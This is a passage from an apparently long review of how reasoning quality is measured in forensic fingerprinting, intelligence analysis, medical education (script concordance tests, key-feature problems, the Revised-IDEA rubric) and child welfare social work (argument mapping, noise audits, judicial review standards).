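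The number of matching points examiners marked was closely tied to their conclusion. For pairs of prints from the same finger, examiners who had marked 12 or more matching points failed to declare a match only 1.6% of the time, according to a 2015 *Correction* to the 2014 paper.

Examiners may count points and decide when they have enough, but an examiner who is already convinced may also keep marking points to support her conclusion. Either would produce the same pattern. The study's design helps somewhat, because examiners marked the latent print when they first analyzed it and again when they compared it with the known print. A point that appears only in the second set may be one the examiner had overlooked, or one that the known print led her to see. An auditor who had only the finished markings would not know which points were added during the comparison.

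Marking every feature may also make an examiner more careful than she is in everyday casework, which is the familiar problem of reactivity.

### The written justification and the actual reasoning

Most auditors see only the finished document. An intelligence analyst might decide within a minute that a country's tanks are going to invade, then spend the afternoon writing a balanced discussion of whether they are there for military exercises. A rater would give her good marks for considering an alternative she never took seriously. People can also give such reasons without intending to deceive. When researchers secretly swapped photographs that people had chosen, some explained choices they had not made, and their explanations read much like genuine ones. Graders of clinical notes and child protection assessments have the same difficulty.

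Grading can make a document a less accurate record of the thinking behind it. The Defense Intelligence Agency encourages its analysts to consult a list of desirable characteristics starting with the first draft. Their readers probably benefit, but the grades partly measure how well analysts write to the list. Editors may also have supplied some of the reasoning, and a team's report does not record any one person's thinking.

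Sometimes the decision comes before the analysis. Marcoci and colleagues describe the case of Curve Ball, the informant behind much of the claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. Before the war, the only US intelligence official who had met him raised doubts about his credibility. A senior CIA officer replied that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curve Ball said", but suggested including a sentence or two of warning in the interest of truth. The warning might well have improved the analysis's grade for sourcing, but by the officer's own account it would not have changed the decision.

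How much this matters depends on the purpose of the audit. A minister who wants to know whether the evidence supports a conclusion can judge the written argument, regardless of the order in which the analyst thought of it. An employer who wants to know how the analyst thinks needs material from before she made up her mind, such as dated notes or early drafts. The analyst could write those for show too. But if she writes in Monday's note that an exercise is the most likely explanation, then dismisses the idea in one line of Friday's report, the auditor at least knows what to ask her about.

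## How has medicine measured clinical reasoning?

Clinical reasoning is roughly the thinking that takes a doctor from a patient's story and test results to a diagnosis and a treatment, though Gruppen (2016) points out in *Clinical Reasoning* that the field has no generally accepted definition of it. It is hard to measure, even though a medical school can give every student the same patient and compare their answers with a known diagnosis. That should be a big advantage over intelligence auditors, who have to grade whatever reports the analysts happened to write. Each of the main instruments captures a different part of clinical reasoning.

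### Why one case is not enough

In the 1970s Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka hired actors to play patients and filmed doctors thinking aloud as they worked towards a diagnosis. The doctors then commented on the film. *Medical Problem Solving* (1978), the book on this research, reports that the doctors typically thought of a few possible diagnoses early on and then looked for facts to test them. Doctors whom colleagues had named as outstanding diagnosticians worked in much the same way as the others. The same doctor could easily do well on one case and badly on the next.

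Researchers call this case specificity, or content specificity, and Gruppen describes it as the most reproducible result since the earliest studies. How well a doctor handles a heart problem doesn't predict well how they will handle a skin problem, and doctors perform inconsistently even across patients with the same diagnosis. He thinks this is because doctors solve cases mainly with knowledge of particular diseases, not with a general reasoning skill. The eye-tracking results from Rotterdam fit this explanation, since the residents who caught a colleague's mistake may simply have known more about the disease.

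A score from one case therefore mostly describes how the doctor handled that case. The Spearman–Brown formula, which gives the reliability of an average of several raters, also works for cases. Suppose that doctors' scores on any two cases correlate at 0.2. Then:

reliability of 16 cases = 16 × 0.2 ÷ (1 + 15 × 0.2) = 3.2 ÷ 4 = 0.80

Test designers often aim for a reliability of at least 0.80. If doctors' scores on different cases correlate at 0.2, that takes 16 cases, which last more than five hours at 20 minutes each. Five cases would give a reliability of only 0.56, and reaching 0.90 would take 36. If the correlation were 0.1, even 0.80 would take 36 cases. Adding examiners is no substitute for adding cases, because ten people who watch a doctor treat one patient learn very little about how she would treat the next.

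*Validity and Reliability of SCOPE* (Sabqat, Noorul Ain and Khan, 2026) measured this effect in a structured oral exam. Overall differences between students accounted for 48% of the variation in marks. Another 20% came from students doing unusually well or badly on particular parts of particular problems. Reliability was 0.79 for ranking the students but 0.70 for comparing each with a fixed standard. The second figure is lower because an unusually hard set of problems lowers everyone's marks, which doesn't change the ranking but can push a competent student below a pass mark. Sabqat and colleagues calculated that more problems per student would substantially improve both figures.

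### Simulations, key features and charts

From the 1960s to the 1980s, examiners favoured long simulations. A candidate met a patient on paper or in person, asked for whatever information she wanted, and was marked on all her decisions. *Dual processing theory and expertsʼ reasoning* (Durning, Dong and colleagues, 2015) reports that this approach proved seriously flawed for licensing doctors, in both reliability and validity. An exam has time for only a few long cases. A candidate who asks for everything will also ask for the right things, so she may earn marks through thoroughness rather than judgement.

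Key-feature problems are much shorter because they ask only about the few decisions that matter most in a case. For example, a man who takes blood thinners has fallen, hit his head and become drowsy, and the candidate has to say what she would do now. She gets credit for ordering an urgent brain scan but not for taking a complete family history. A long exam can include dozens of these problems, which largely solves the problem of case specificity. However, the examiner sees only the decision, not the reasoning behind it. By the definitions used here, a correct answer is an outcome measure, so examiners who use it to judge reasoning assume that right answers come from sound thinking.

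Braun, Borrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Guessing right*, tested the assumption that a correct diagnosis reflects sound reasoning. In their study, 148 medical students in Munich worked through up to 15 computer-simulated patients and wrote a justification for each diagnosis. The students got the diagnosis right 1,135 times. Of the justifications for these correct diagnoses, 92% contained no errors, 7% contained at least one, such as a misread heart tracing, and in 1% the students admitted to guessing. The true share of guesses is probably higher, since a student who has guessed right has little reason to say so. The figures also varied by case, and for one patient with heart failure, only 70% of the correct diagnoses came with a sound explanation. A correct diagnosis is therefore decent evidence of sound reasoning on average, but weaker evidence in some cases.

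Chart-stimulated recall starts from real patients instead. An examiner reads a chart the doctor wrote and asks her about the important points in it, such as why she ordered a scan or sent the patient home. Like other forms of stimulated recall, it can bring out reasons she never wrote down, but she may also give reasons she only works out during the interview. Case specificity applies here too, so a conversation about two or three charts gives only weak evidence for judging a doctor.

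### The script concordance test

In 2000 Bernard Charlin described the script concordance test, which is meant for situations in which good doctors disagree. The candidate reads a short case, a hypothesis and a new piece of information, then judges how the information changes the hypothesis. *Examining response process validity of script concordance testing* (Wan, Tor and Hudson, 2020) gives the example of a 45-year-old man who has had chest pain and breathlessness for five hours. The doctor suspects a clot in the lung, then notices that his right leg is swollen, with dilated veins. The candidate says whether this makes a clot much less likely (−2), less likely (−1), neither more nor less likely (0), more likely (+1) or much more likely (+2).

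The test has no official right answer. A panel of experienced doctors takes it first, and the candidate's credit depends on how many of them gave the same answer:

credit = panellists who chose that answer ÷ panellists who chose the most popular answer

Suppose that ten panellists answer the question about the swollen leg like this:

| Answer | Panellists | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 |
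| 0 | 1 | 1 ÷ 6 = 0.17 |
| +1 | 3 | 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5 |
| +2 | 6 | 6 ÷ 6 = 1 |

A candidate who chooses an answer favored by a minority of the experts gets partial credit, which an ordinary multiple-choice exam would not allow. Oddly, this means that less popular answers tend to earn more credit when the experts disagree more. If the panel had split four, three and three, the two less popular answers would have earned 0.75 each.

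The "script" in the name is an illness script, a bundle of knowledge about how a disease usually arises, looks and develops. In theory, experienced doctors have richer scripts and so interpret new facts better. *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) infers that someone who agrees closely with the panel is making good use of the information. Scores rise with experience. In *Construct validity of script concordance testing*, fourth-year medical students averaged 68.9 and third-years 64.0, and in a separate comparison 13 general practitioners averaged 70.4 and students 64.9. This is some support for the test, but scores on a quiz about medical facts would probably rise with experience too.

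### Beating the test by sitting on the fence

Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013), in *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test*, scores, made three objections.

They argued that partial credit makes the answer key illogical. For instance, if six panellists think a finding makes a disease more likely and three think it makes the disease less likely, candidates can earn credit for either of two contradictory answers.

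They also argued that claims about the test's reliability were premature. Researchers had mostly reported coefficient alpha, a statistic based on how strongly scores on a test's questions correlate with one another. It does not show whether a different panel would have produced different scores, or whether candidates would score the same if they took the test again.

Lineberry and colleagues' most damaging objection was that candidates can do well by avoiding strong answers. Panels choose −2 and +2, the ends of the scale, less often than the middle, so those answers earn less on average. When they reanalysed an earlier test, they found that candidates could have raised their scores greatly by never choosing −2 or +2. Someone who answered 0 to every question would have beaten most of the people who took the test honestly. Lineberry and colleagues concluded that nobody should recommend this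 way of scoring.

Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores*, replied that this result came from a single test with a panel of only eight, when earlier work suggested that important exams need at least 15. They repeated the exercise on three published tests with larger panels:

| Test | Average real score | Score for answering 0 throughout | Average score for random answers |
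|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation oncology | 59.3 | 52.2 | 35.8 |
| Neurology | 67.9 | 53.2 | 35.9 |
| General surgery | 68.1 | 51.7 | 42.6 |

With these panels, the trick no longer beats the average candidate, but it still works far too well. In radiation oncology, a candidate who used it without reading the questions would have matched the medical students' average score of 51.6. Lubarsky and colleagues found no sign that anyone had used the trick, but they accept that it poses a significant threat to the test's validity.

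They propose removing questions for which 0 is the panel's favourite answer. Once these made up less than 7% of the radiation oncology test, a candidate who always answered 0 scored more than two standard deviations below the average. But such questions check whether a doctor can recognise an irrelevant fact, which she needs to do every day. Other researchers found that candidates could gain by avoiding −2 and +2 unless one of these extremes was the panel's favourite answer to about half the questions. In the three tests above, the share was between 15% and 29%. In Lubarsky and colleagues' version of the scale, the extremes mean that a diagnosis is almost ruled out or almost certain. Making both changes would therefore make the test harder to game, but would remove much of the uncertainty it was invented to examine.

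### How steady is the panel?

Script concordance tests use experts' answers as the answer key, so it matters whether the experts would give the same answers again. In *Experts’ responses in script concordance tests*, Lineberry, Hornos and colleagues (2019) asked ten Argentine gastroenterologists to redo 15 cases nine months after they had served on a panel. Their agreement with their own earlier answers was 0.33 on a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, although they had reported being confident in their answers.

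The questions themselves caused some of the trouble. They asked whether a new fact made an action more or less suitable, but in 20% of instances the expert would not normally have considered the action at all, and in 36% the expert would have gathered more information first. Experts also changed their preferred answer in 20% of instances after reading colleagues' reasons. Such changes are reasonable, but they mean a candidate's mark can depend on whether the panel had discussed the case.

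Wan and colleagues respond that experts vary like this on complex and controversial cases, but are less likely to on simple ones. That is plausible, and evidence from ten specialists in one field cannot settle the question. But using simple cases brings back the earlier problem, because the test becomes more like ordinary multiple choice as it gets easier for experts to agree.

### The reasoning behind the answers

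The obvious way to find out whether a script concordance score reflects reasoning is to ask people why they chose their answers. In the main study by Wan and colleagues, 209 Australian medical students typed an explanation for each answer before choosing it. One of the researchers then compared the explanations with the panel's reasoning:

| Credit for the answer | Answers | Answers whose reasoning fitted the credit |
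|---|---|---|
| Full | 1,679 | 1,673 with sound reasoning |
| Partial | 700 | 696 with sound reasoning |
| None | 315 | 312 with faulty reasoning |

Agreement above 99% would be extraordinary for any measure of reasoning, and there are reasons to doubt it. One person did all the sorting, and no second coder checked it. The result is also hard to reconcile with an example from the same paper. In one question, students had to judge whether relief from antacids made an endoscopy (looking into the stomach with a camera) more or less appropriate for a man with three days of stomach pain. The panel's most popular answer was "much less". According to Wan and colleagues, "a significant number of students" assumed that the pain had come back after earlier treatment, reasonably chose "more", and received no credit. Yet across all 38 questions, the paper reports only three answers in which sound reasoning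 earned no credit because no panellist had agreed.

Other researchers have found a looser connection between scores and reasoning. In an earlier study that Wan and colleagues describe, trainee paediatricians explained their answers to six cases. Some had reached high-scoring answers through faulty reasoning, while others had reasoned well but chosen low-scoring answers or misunderstood the question. Gawad, Wood and colleagues (2021) interviewed ten surgical residents and five surgeons for *How do cognitive processes influence script concordance test responses?* The participants' test answers depended partly on experience and deliberation, as the test's designers intended, but also on how they interpreted particular words, whether they disagreed with the proposed treatment, and whether they wanted to look confident or humble.

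These findings conflict less than they seem to. A candidate might correctly explain why a swollen leg points to a clot, but modestly choose +1 instead of +2. A researcher who sorts explanations into sound and faulty would count this as sound reasoning that earned partial credit, which supports the test, even though the candidate lost half a mark because of her temperament.

Panellists make similar mistakes. In *Script concordance test issues*, Perdrix, Pinsault and Dionne (2026) had 16 experienced physiotherapists answer 21 questions and briefly justify each answer. The researchers judged 37 of the 336 answers (11%) to be inconsistent with the justification. For 20 of these, the justification was too incomplete to be sure, so the firmer figure is 17 (5%). A statistical check for unusual answers missed all six of the clearest contradictions. It did flag one expert whose answers matched the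 justifications but, in the view of two reviewers, were clinically wrong on five questions. Under the usual scoring, any student who shares a mistake like that gets partial credit for it. Perdrix and colleagues recommend combining statistics with a reading of the justifications before using a panel's answers, which seems worth the extra effort.

### Grading admission notes with Revised-IDEA

When a patient enters hospital, a doctor writes an admission note with a summary, a likely diagnosis and a plan. These notes are an attractive source of evidence about reasoning because they already exist for every kind of patient. *Development of a Clinical Reasoning Documentation Assessment Tool* (Schaye, Miller and colleagues, 2021) introduced a rubric for them called Revised-IDEA. The older IDEA rubric had the same four domains but did not describe what earned each mark.

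| Domain | Points | What earns them |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive summary | 0–4 | One each for key risk factors, the main complaint, its time course, and medical terms that sum up the problem |
| Differential diagnosis | 0–2 | 1 for possibilities that are only implied, given as a broad category or not clearly ranked; 2 for naming and ranking them |
| Explanation of the lead diagnosis | 0–2 | 1 for one objective fact in its support; 2 for two or more |
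| Alternative diagnoses explained | 0–2 | 1 for one objective fact about at least one alternative; 2 for two or more |

Suppose a resident describes a woman who recently had hip surgery, has been breathless for two days and is now in acute respiratory failure. This summary earns all 4 of the points available for it. He ranks a clot in the lung above pneumonia (2 points), citing her swollen leg and clear chest X-ray (2 points), and adds that pneumonia is less likely because she has no fever (1 point). His total is 9 out of 10, and it would still be 9 if she turned out to have pneumonia. In the study, the raters saw only the final part of each note and did not check whether the reasoning was medically accurate. Schaye and colleagues expect supervisors who use the rubric to check accuracy too.

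Four doctors developed the rubric over three rounds, using 90 practice notes. They then rated 252 notes by 30 residents and fellows (doctors training in a subspecialty) at a New York medical centre. On the 50 notes that three of the doctors all graded, their agreement (intraclass correlation) was 0.84, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 0.90. In a first round with the old rubric it was 0.55, but that figure is very uncertain because it comes from only 15 notes.

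A correlation of 0.84 is excellent, and much higher than the Melbourne raters achieved with intelligence reports. Counting objective facts leaves less room for opinion than judging whether an argument is coherent. But these raters had also written the rubric and settled their disagreements over three rounds. Other teachers found the rubric easy to use after a 15-minute introduction, but Schaye and colleagues don't report how closely those teachers agreed. They also don't state whether 0.84 describes one rater or the average of three. If it is an average, the Spearman–Brown formula gives about 0.64 for one rater, and that lower figure would apply to the four-fifths of the notes that a single rater graded.

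The doctors set 6 as the threshold for high quality, and 134 of the 252 notes (53%) reached it. They used the Hofstee method, in which each judge names the lowest and highest acceptable values for both the cut-off and the failure rate. The final cut-off is a compromise between these opinions and the actual scores. The 53% therefore partly reflects how many failures the four doctors would accept, and another panel could have produced a different figure from the same notes.

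Notes averaged 3.4 out of 4 for the summary but only 0.5 out of 2 for explaining an alternative diagnosis. A resident with full marks for the summary needs only two of the other six points to reach the threshold, so a note can count as high quality without explaining any alternative. A supervisor who wants to know whether trainees consider other diagnoses should therefore look at the score for that domain rather than the total.

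### Right and wrong diagnoses compared

Durning and colleagues studied how doctors reason when they are right and when they are wrong. They gave 22 qualified specialists in internal medicine 32 exam questions that each described a patient and asked for the most likely diagnosis. The doctors had up to 60 seconds to read each question and seven seconds to choose an answer. Afterwards, they reviewed the questions and described their thinking. Two coders sorted each account by type. "The patient has X, Y and Z, so this is the diagnosis" counted as pattern recognition, while weighing one diagnosis against another counted as analysis.

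| Reasoning described | Share of correct answers | Share of incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern recognition | 56% | 33% |
| Both | 30% | 29% |
| Analysis | 7% | 16% |
| Guessing | 4% | 17% |
| Unclassifiable | 3% | 5% |

The doctors answered about 42% of the questions correctly. Given that, pattern recognition led to the right answer roughly 55% of the time, a mixture of the two 43%, and analysis 24%. (The paper gives higher figures, of around 60%, 50% and 30–35%, but these would hold only if right and wrong answers had been equally common.)

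This does not mean that doctors should stop analysing. A doctor who recognises a disease doesn't need to compare it with others, so doctors probably analyse most often when they are already having difficulty. Seven seconds is also very little time to weigh five options. Durning and colleagues collected the accounts afterwards so that talking would not disturb fast, intuitive thinking, but some doctors may have forgotten diseases they had considered.

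Even so, a rubric that gave marks for discussing alternatives would have favoured the kind of account that more often accompanied a wrong answer.

In *A mixed-methods exploration of cognitive dispositions to respond and clinical reasoning errors* (2018), Surry, Torre and colleagues looked for cognitive biases in similar accounts of reasoning. Fourteen people, from medical students to senior doctors, each answered 15 multiple-choice questions about diagnosis, tests or treatment. After every five questions, they described how they had reached their answers. The researchers found at least one bias in 86% of the accounts behind wrong answers and in 47% of those behind right ones. Each additional type of bias multiplied the odds of a wrong answer by about 1.7.

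The coders found a supposed bias in the reasoning for almost half of the right answers, so finding one is a poor sign that an individual decision was wrong. Premature closure, or settling on an answer too early, was slightly more common with right answers (10%) than wrong ones (8%). The coders found omission bias, a preference for doing less, in the reasoning for 16 wrong answers and one right one. If waiting had been the correct choice on those questions, they might have read the same remarks as prudence. Two of the three coders did not know how the participants had scored, but all three were doctors and could often have recognised a wrong answer from the participant's account. Gaps or errors in medical knowledge were at least as common as biases, occurring with 94% of wrong answers and 47% of right ones, as one would expect from Gruppen's emphasis on knowledge.

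### Feedback and high-stakes exams

France added script concordance questions to its national exam for medical students in 2024. The official rules, *Règles générales de notation* (Conseil scientifique en médecine, 2024), use the standard scoring, so if 13 of 20 panellists choose −1 and five choose 0, a candidate who answers 0 gets 5/13 of a mark. Candidates must score at least 14 out of 20 on essential knowledge to pass, but script concordance questions don't count towards that score.

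Script concordance questions do count towards a candidate's residency ranking, however. Vicente and Etienne (2025) state in *Mémento du candidat*, a guide to the October 2025 exam, that exam marks make up 60% of the overall score France uses to match graduates to residencies. Unusual answers to these questions won't fail anyone, but they could help to keep a candidate out of a preferred specialty, such as cardiology.

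The evidence does not support much confidence in using script concordance tests to rank candidates. Ranking depends on small differences in marks, and a different panel, or the same panel nine months later, could change them. In *Tests de Concordance de Script (TCS)*, de Prost (2025) told the council of a Paris-area medical faculty that the format was due to grow to 10% of the exam. The main papers have 270 to 330 questions, so that is around 30. This is fewer than the 75 questions, three on each of 25 cases, that worked best in research cited in *Constructing a question bank based on script concordance approach*. The best defence of the arrangement is that the other 90% of the French exam will dilute any errors. The exam also includes key-feature problems, which are easier to justify in a ranking because examiners can check the expected decisions against medical evidence.

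Script concordance questions are much better suited to teaching than to assessment. Lineberry and colleagues showed how unsteady experts' answers were and suggested using the questions to guide learning. The Australian students saw the panel's reasons as soon as they finished and discussed the common mistakes in class. A panellist's eccentric answer does little harm there, because students can read the explanation and disagree with it.

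Schaye and colleagues designed Revised-IDEA for feedback, and it suits that purpose. A resident who gets 0 for alternatives can see what to add to the next note. They did not test whether residents who receive such scores go on to write better notes or make better diagnoses, and they had too few trainees to compare the scores with any other measure of ability. Until someone does this research, a residency programme would be unwise to fail a doctor for averaging 5 instead of 6, particularly if most of her notes were about chest pain.

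## How has social work measured reasoning and decision quality?

Someone assessing a social worker's decision seldom has an answer to check it against, whereas a medical examiner usually knows what was wrong with the patient. If a social worker leaves a child at home and nobody reports any harm over the next year, the child may still have been harmed without anyone noticing. Nordmo, Wilkins and Nordmo (2025), in *Unwanted variability in child welfare decision-making*, add that the events researchers use to check predictions are unreliable. For example, victims conceal domestic abuse, and one judge may treat an act as a crime when another would not.

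Some researchers have checked predictions anyway. In a series of studies that Nordmo and colleagues describe, Wilkins and Meindl asked child welfare workers in the UK how likely various future events were in particular families. On average, the forecasts were close to chance, and the workers tended to overestimate the likelihood of bad outcomes. But it may be impossible to predict much about a family from a short written case. If so, someone who reasoned perfectly would also have scored badly.

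### Learning mainly from deaths

In England, the law requires a review when an adult has died and abuse or neglect may have been a factor, or when an adult has suffered serious abuse or neglect and there are concerns about how services protected them. Some reviews involve self-neglect, where people stop looking after their health, hygiene or home, or refuse help that would reduce the risk. Lilly, Rakow and colleagues (2025), in *Development of a methodology for measuring the quality of statutory social workers’…*, report that reviews of these cases suggest social workers could have formulated the risk better, been more curious in looking for information, and better balanced respecting the person's wishes with protecting them.

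Inquiries into children's deaths have also repeatedly found that professionals had information about a child but failed to draw the right conclusions from it, according to *Evaluation of the Safeguarding Children Assessment and Analysis Framework (SAAF)* (Macdonald, Lewis and colleagues, 2017).

These criticisms may well be fair, but cases that ended in disaster are a poor sample for judging how social workers usually reason. Suppose the social worker never asked who else lived in the home in 60 out of 100 fatal cases. If the same is true of 60 out of 100 ordinary cases, the omission doesn't help explain the deaths, although it may still be bad practice. The reviewers also know how each case ended, and knowing the outcome made anaesthetists judge the same care much more harshly.

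These reviews also concentrate on one kind of mistake, because they usually follow cases where services did too little and the harm was tragic and conspicuous. Nordmo and colleagues point out that unnecessary intervention also harms families, particularly in marginalised groups, but that this harm is easier to overlook. If social workers review their decisions mainly after deaths, they will learn far more about missed dangers than about needless investigations and removals.

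### Mapping the argument

A few researchers have instead studied how social workers reason about invented cases, before anything has gone wrong. In *Uncovering social workers' knowledge use*, Wallander (2022) interviewed 35 Swedish practitioners, who had worked in child welfare for nine years on average, and 11 social work students near the end of their degrees. Everyone received two four-page vignettes, about a boy of four and a half and a 16-year-old girl. They thought aloud about one vignette, saying what the problem was and what should happen next, and then typed answers to detailed questions about the other.

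To compare the two sets of answers, Wallander used a model of argument that the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin published in 1958. It divides an argument into parts, which are easiest to see in an example based on the Swedish interviews:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Data | A small child's teeth are in poor condition |
| Conclusion | The parents are neglecting the child |
| Rule (Toulmin's "warrant") | If a small child's teeth are in this state, it is a sign of neglect |
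| Backing for the rule | Dental care is a basic need, and parents are responsible for it |
| Certainty ("qualifier") | Quite sure |
| Exception ("rebuttal") | Unless the teeth are naturally a bit yellow |

Wallander added a seventh part, the source of the knowledge, such as a book or experience at work. She then recorded which parts each person had supplied. The table shows how many of the 46 participants stated some of them:

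| Part stated | Problem, thinking aloud | Problem, answering questions | Action, thinking aloud | Action, answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit rule | 33 | 23 | 32 | 38 |
| Backing | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Certainty | 7 | 40 | 15 | 42 |
| Exception | 2 | 5 | 15 | 25 |

The questions made people's arguments more complete overall. On an index that gave one point for most parts of an argument and two for backing, the average rose from 3.18 to 4.17 for the problem and from 3.83 to 5.00 for the proposed action. But much of the increase is hard to interpret. Nearly everyone answered a question about how certain they were, but this doesn't show that they had considered their certainty when they reached the conclusion. Wallander accepts that such thinking may have been absent, not just unspoken, when people thought aloud. If it was absent, they might have been at risk of noticing only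 what fitted their first idea.

The question about exceptions is more revealing because people have to think about what circumstances might change their minds. About half could name one that would change what they proposed to do, but only five named one that would change their view of what was wrong. Overlooking this second kind of exception can badly damage a child protection assessment, since a sensible plan for a neglected child may be useless if the child is in fact ill.

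Another reason for caution is that the think-aloud task always came first. The interviews lasted two to three hours, so practice or tiredness may have affected the answers to the questions. People also spoke about 4,200 words on average in the think-aloud task but typed only about 800 in answer to the questions. This gave them far more opportunity to state a rule when speaking, which may be why fewer people stated one about the problem in their typed answers. Wallander also did all the coding herself, in three rounds, and counted only each person's most complete argument.

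Wallander notes that a complete argument can also be a bad one. A social worker who thinks all single fathers are dangerous could get a high score on the index by stating that rule, backing it with a theory about men, and saying she is quite sure. But a supervisor could at least see the rule and object to it.

Kleipoedszus (2024) also used Toulmin's model in *Knowledge Strategies for making Safeguarding decisions in Social Work*, a doctoral thesis on 24 social workers with experience of protecting children. The social workers thought aloud while making decisions about fictional children and filled in a questionnaire about their values. Few at any level of experience raised exceptions to their own arguments. Novices tended to support their claims with general rules, while competent and expert practitioners relied more on evidence from the case.

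An assessor who awarded a point for every rule stated would therefore tend to favour the novices, just as counting diagnoses favours the medical trainee who lists six. An experienced social worker may see no need to say that bruises on a baby who cannot yet crawl are alarming, or she may have stopped checking whether her rules apply. An assessor cannot tell which from the transcript alone.

Kleipoedszus also found that participants often judged the risk to be higher as they received more information, and that they leaned strongly towards treating a case as one for child protection. This could be a bias towards caution, or a reasonable response if most of the added facts were worrying. Participants who placed more weight on tradition and stability focused on understanding how the family worked, while those more open to change paid more attention to factors such as abuse. The study had only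 24 participants, divided by both experience and values, so these comparisons are better treated as hypotheses to test.

### Same facts, different decisions

Social workers can mention all the right considerations and still disagree about what to do. Nordmo and colleagues describe a Spanish study by Mosteiro and colleagues (2018) in which child protection professionals read the same case, and 62% recommended keeping the family together while 38% recommended separating them. Both groups used similar kinds of argument, but they interpreted and weighted the criteria differently. Both could therefore get full marks on a rubric that only checked whether they had discussed criteria such as the parents' willingness to cooperate.

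In New Zealand, Emily Keddell compared "risk-averse" and "risk-friendly" practitioners. Both groups drew on the same knowledge and noticed similar dangers and strengths in the family. The risk-averse practitioners were more certain, thought the children were less safe, and expected worse harm if nobody intervened. The risk-friendly practitioners were more tentative and paid more attention to immediate pressures on the family than to its long-term prospects.

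A noise audit measures noise, meaning unwanted variation between judgements that ought to be the same. Several people independently judge the same cases, and the auditor calculates how widely their answers vary. The main advantage for social work is that nobody needs to know the right answer. If one worker describes a child's care as close to normal and another describes the same care as severe neglect, at least one of them must be wrong.

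Nordmo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of noise. Level noise arises because some people are generally stricter than others. Pattern noise is the disagreement that remains, as when a usually lenient worker is unusually strict about drinking. Suppose that three workers rate the care in three families from 1 (severe neglect) to 9 (normal care):

| | Family 1 | Family 2 | Family 3 | Worker's average |
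|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Worker B | 4 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Worker C | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The variance, or average squared distance from the mean, is 2.67 for the ratings of family 1 and 0.67 for each of the others. Total noise is the average of these three figures, 1.33. The variance of the workers' own averages is 0.67, so:

share of level noise = 0.67 ÷ 1.33 = 50%

Worker A is the strictest overall, and telling her so might help. But worker B is stricter than worker C on average and more lenient about family 3. General advice to be more or less strict would not remove that disagreement.

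For the real audit, 49 Norwegian child welfare workers rated ten invented cases on this scale. The researchers wrote the cases with three agency heads, who considered them realistic. One case described a caseworker's suspicions of violence at length, and another was a brief referral from a kindergarten with little information beyond a child's worrying behaviour. Reliability was 0.50 (95% interval 0.40 to 0.60) on Gwet's AC2, a statistic that measures agreement beyond chance and gives partial credit for near misses. It therefore isn't directly comparable with the intraclass correlations for intelligence reports and medical notes. For some cases, the ratings were hard to distinguish from random numbers.

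Level noise made up 24.7% of the total. Some of this is probably luck, since a few workers would have looked strict over ten cases even if everyone had the same general standard. Luck alone would produce about 10%, and allowing for it lowers the estimate to roughly (0.247 − 0.10) ÷ 0.90 = 16%. Most of the disagreement was therefore about particular cases. This disagreement probably includes some inconsistency within individual workers, because each worker rated each case only once on this scale.

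Six months later, the researchers tried to reduce the noise by having 44 workers rate the same ten cases on three to five separate concerns, such as violence, alcohol and drugs, or a parent's mental health. They averaged these ratings into an overall score for each case. Breaking up judgements like this has reduced noise in other fields, but here reliability rose only from 0.501 to 0.543. The 95% interval for the change ran from −0.05 to 0.13, so the method could have helped noticeably or made things slightly worse.

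Nordmo and colleagues suggest that the separate questions were still too vague, because each worker had to decide what counted as a worrying amount of drinking. Averaging may also be the wrong way to combine the answers. If a worker rated the risk of violence at 9, the most worrying score, and three other concerns at 1, the child's average would be 3. That average would dangerously understate the risk of violence, even if every worker agreed on it.

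The audit cannot show which workers should change. Nordmo and colleagues propose telling workers how their ratings compare with their peers', for example that they are lower than 80% of them, and giving them time to reflect. This seems useful as long as nobody treats the average as the correct answer. If most workers in an office underestimate the danger of domestic violence, a worker who judges it correctly will appear to be wrong.

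### Decisions made in teams

The people in this audit worked alone, whereas Norwegian child welfare teams make major decisions together after reviewing the whole file. Averaging several independent opinions would reduce the noise, as it does with raters' grades, but colleagues who discuss a case together don't give independent opinions. If the team leader speaks first, six people may contribute little more than one opinion. Wallander cites the social work researcher Eileen Munro's observation that case conferences tend towards consensus and away from critical discussion.

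Researchers have often observed real meetings to study how social workers reason. Lilly and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on how social workers make decisions, and 15 of them reported observations. None of the 15 quantified what the researchers saw. Observation can show that nobody challenged the first explanation in a particular meeting, but no one has yet used it to measure whether one team reasons better than another.

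### Judicial review as a standard

Under English law, social workers employed by a local authority are public officers, so a person affected by their decisions may be able to seek judicial review. The judge examines how the public body reached the decision, not whether the decision was right. Lilly and colleagues set out the principles that judges use, which come from earlier cases.

A 1948 case between a cinema company and Wednesbury Corporation established that public officers must act lawfully, take account of everything relevant and ignore everything irrelevant. In a 1985 case about civil service unions, the court held that decisions must not be illegal, irrational or procedurally improper. Professional decisions must also agree with a responsible body of professional opinion that has a logical basis. A social worker may follow one respectable school of thought even if colleagues from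 another would disagree.

This is a process standard. Suppose a social worker refuses to arrange home care for a man with dementia because his neighbour is rude to her. Even if the man manages perfectly well without it, she should not have considered the neighbour's manners, because they were irrelevant. If she had assessed his needs properly and he then had an accident nobody could have foreseen, the accident alone would not make her decision unlawful.

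Judicial review is a limited measure of quality, though. It applies only to decisions that someone challenges, and it determines only whether they were lawful, so a barely adequate assessment and an excellent one could both be upheld.

### Turning the law into a score

Lilly and colleagues tried to build a graded measure on these legal principles. They first looked for an existing one in 76 papers published in English in peer-reviewed journals since 1990, but none measured the overall quality of social workers' decisions. Four measured some aspect of those decisions. Two compared judgements about children with what happened later, and another judged the effects of a court deadline by its outcomes. The fourth studied how gathering information was related to forming hypotheses, but did not connect this with quality. In 41 of the 76 papers, researchers relied entirely on what social workers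 said about themselves.

The new measure concerns adults whose own wishes may put them at risk. Lilly and colleagues give the example of someone who refuses a meals service so they can cook for themselves, but who no longer eats because their memory and thinking are declining. The social worker has to respect the person's wishes and protect their health, and there is no exact rule for balancing the two.

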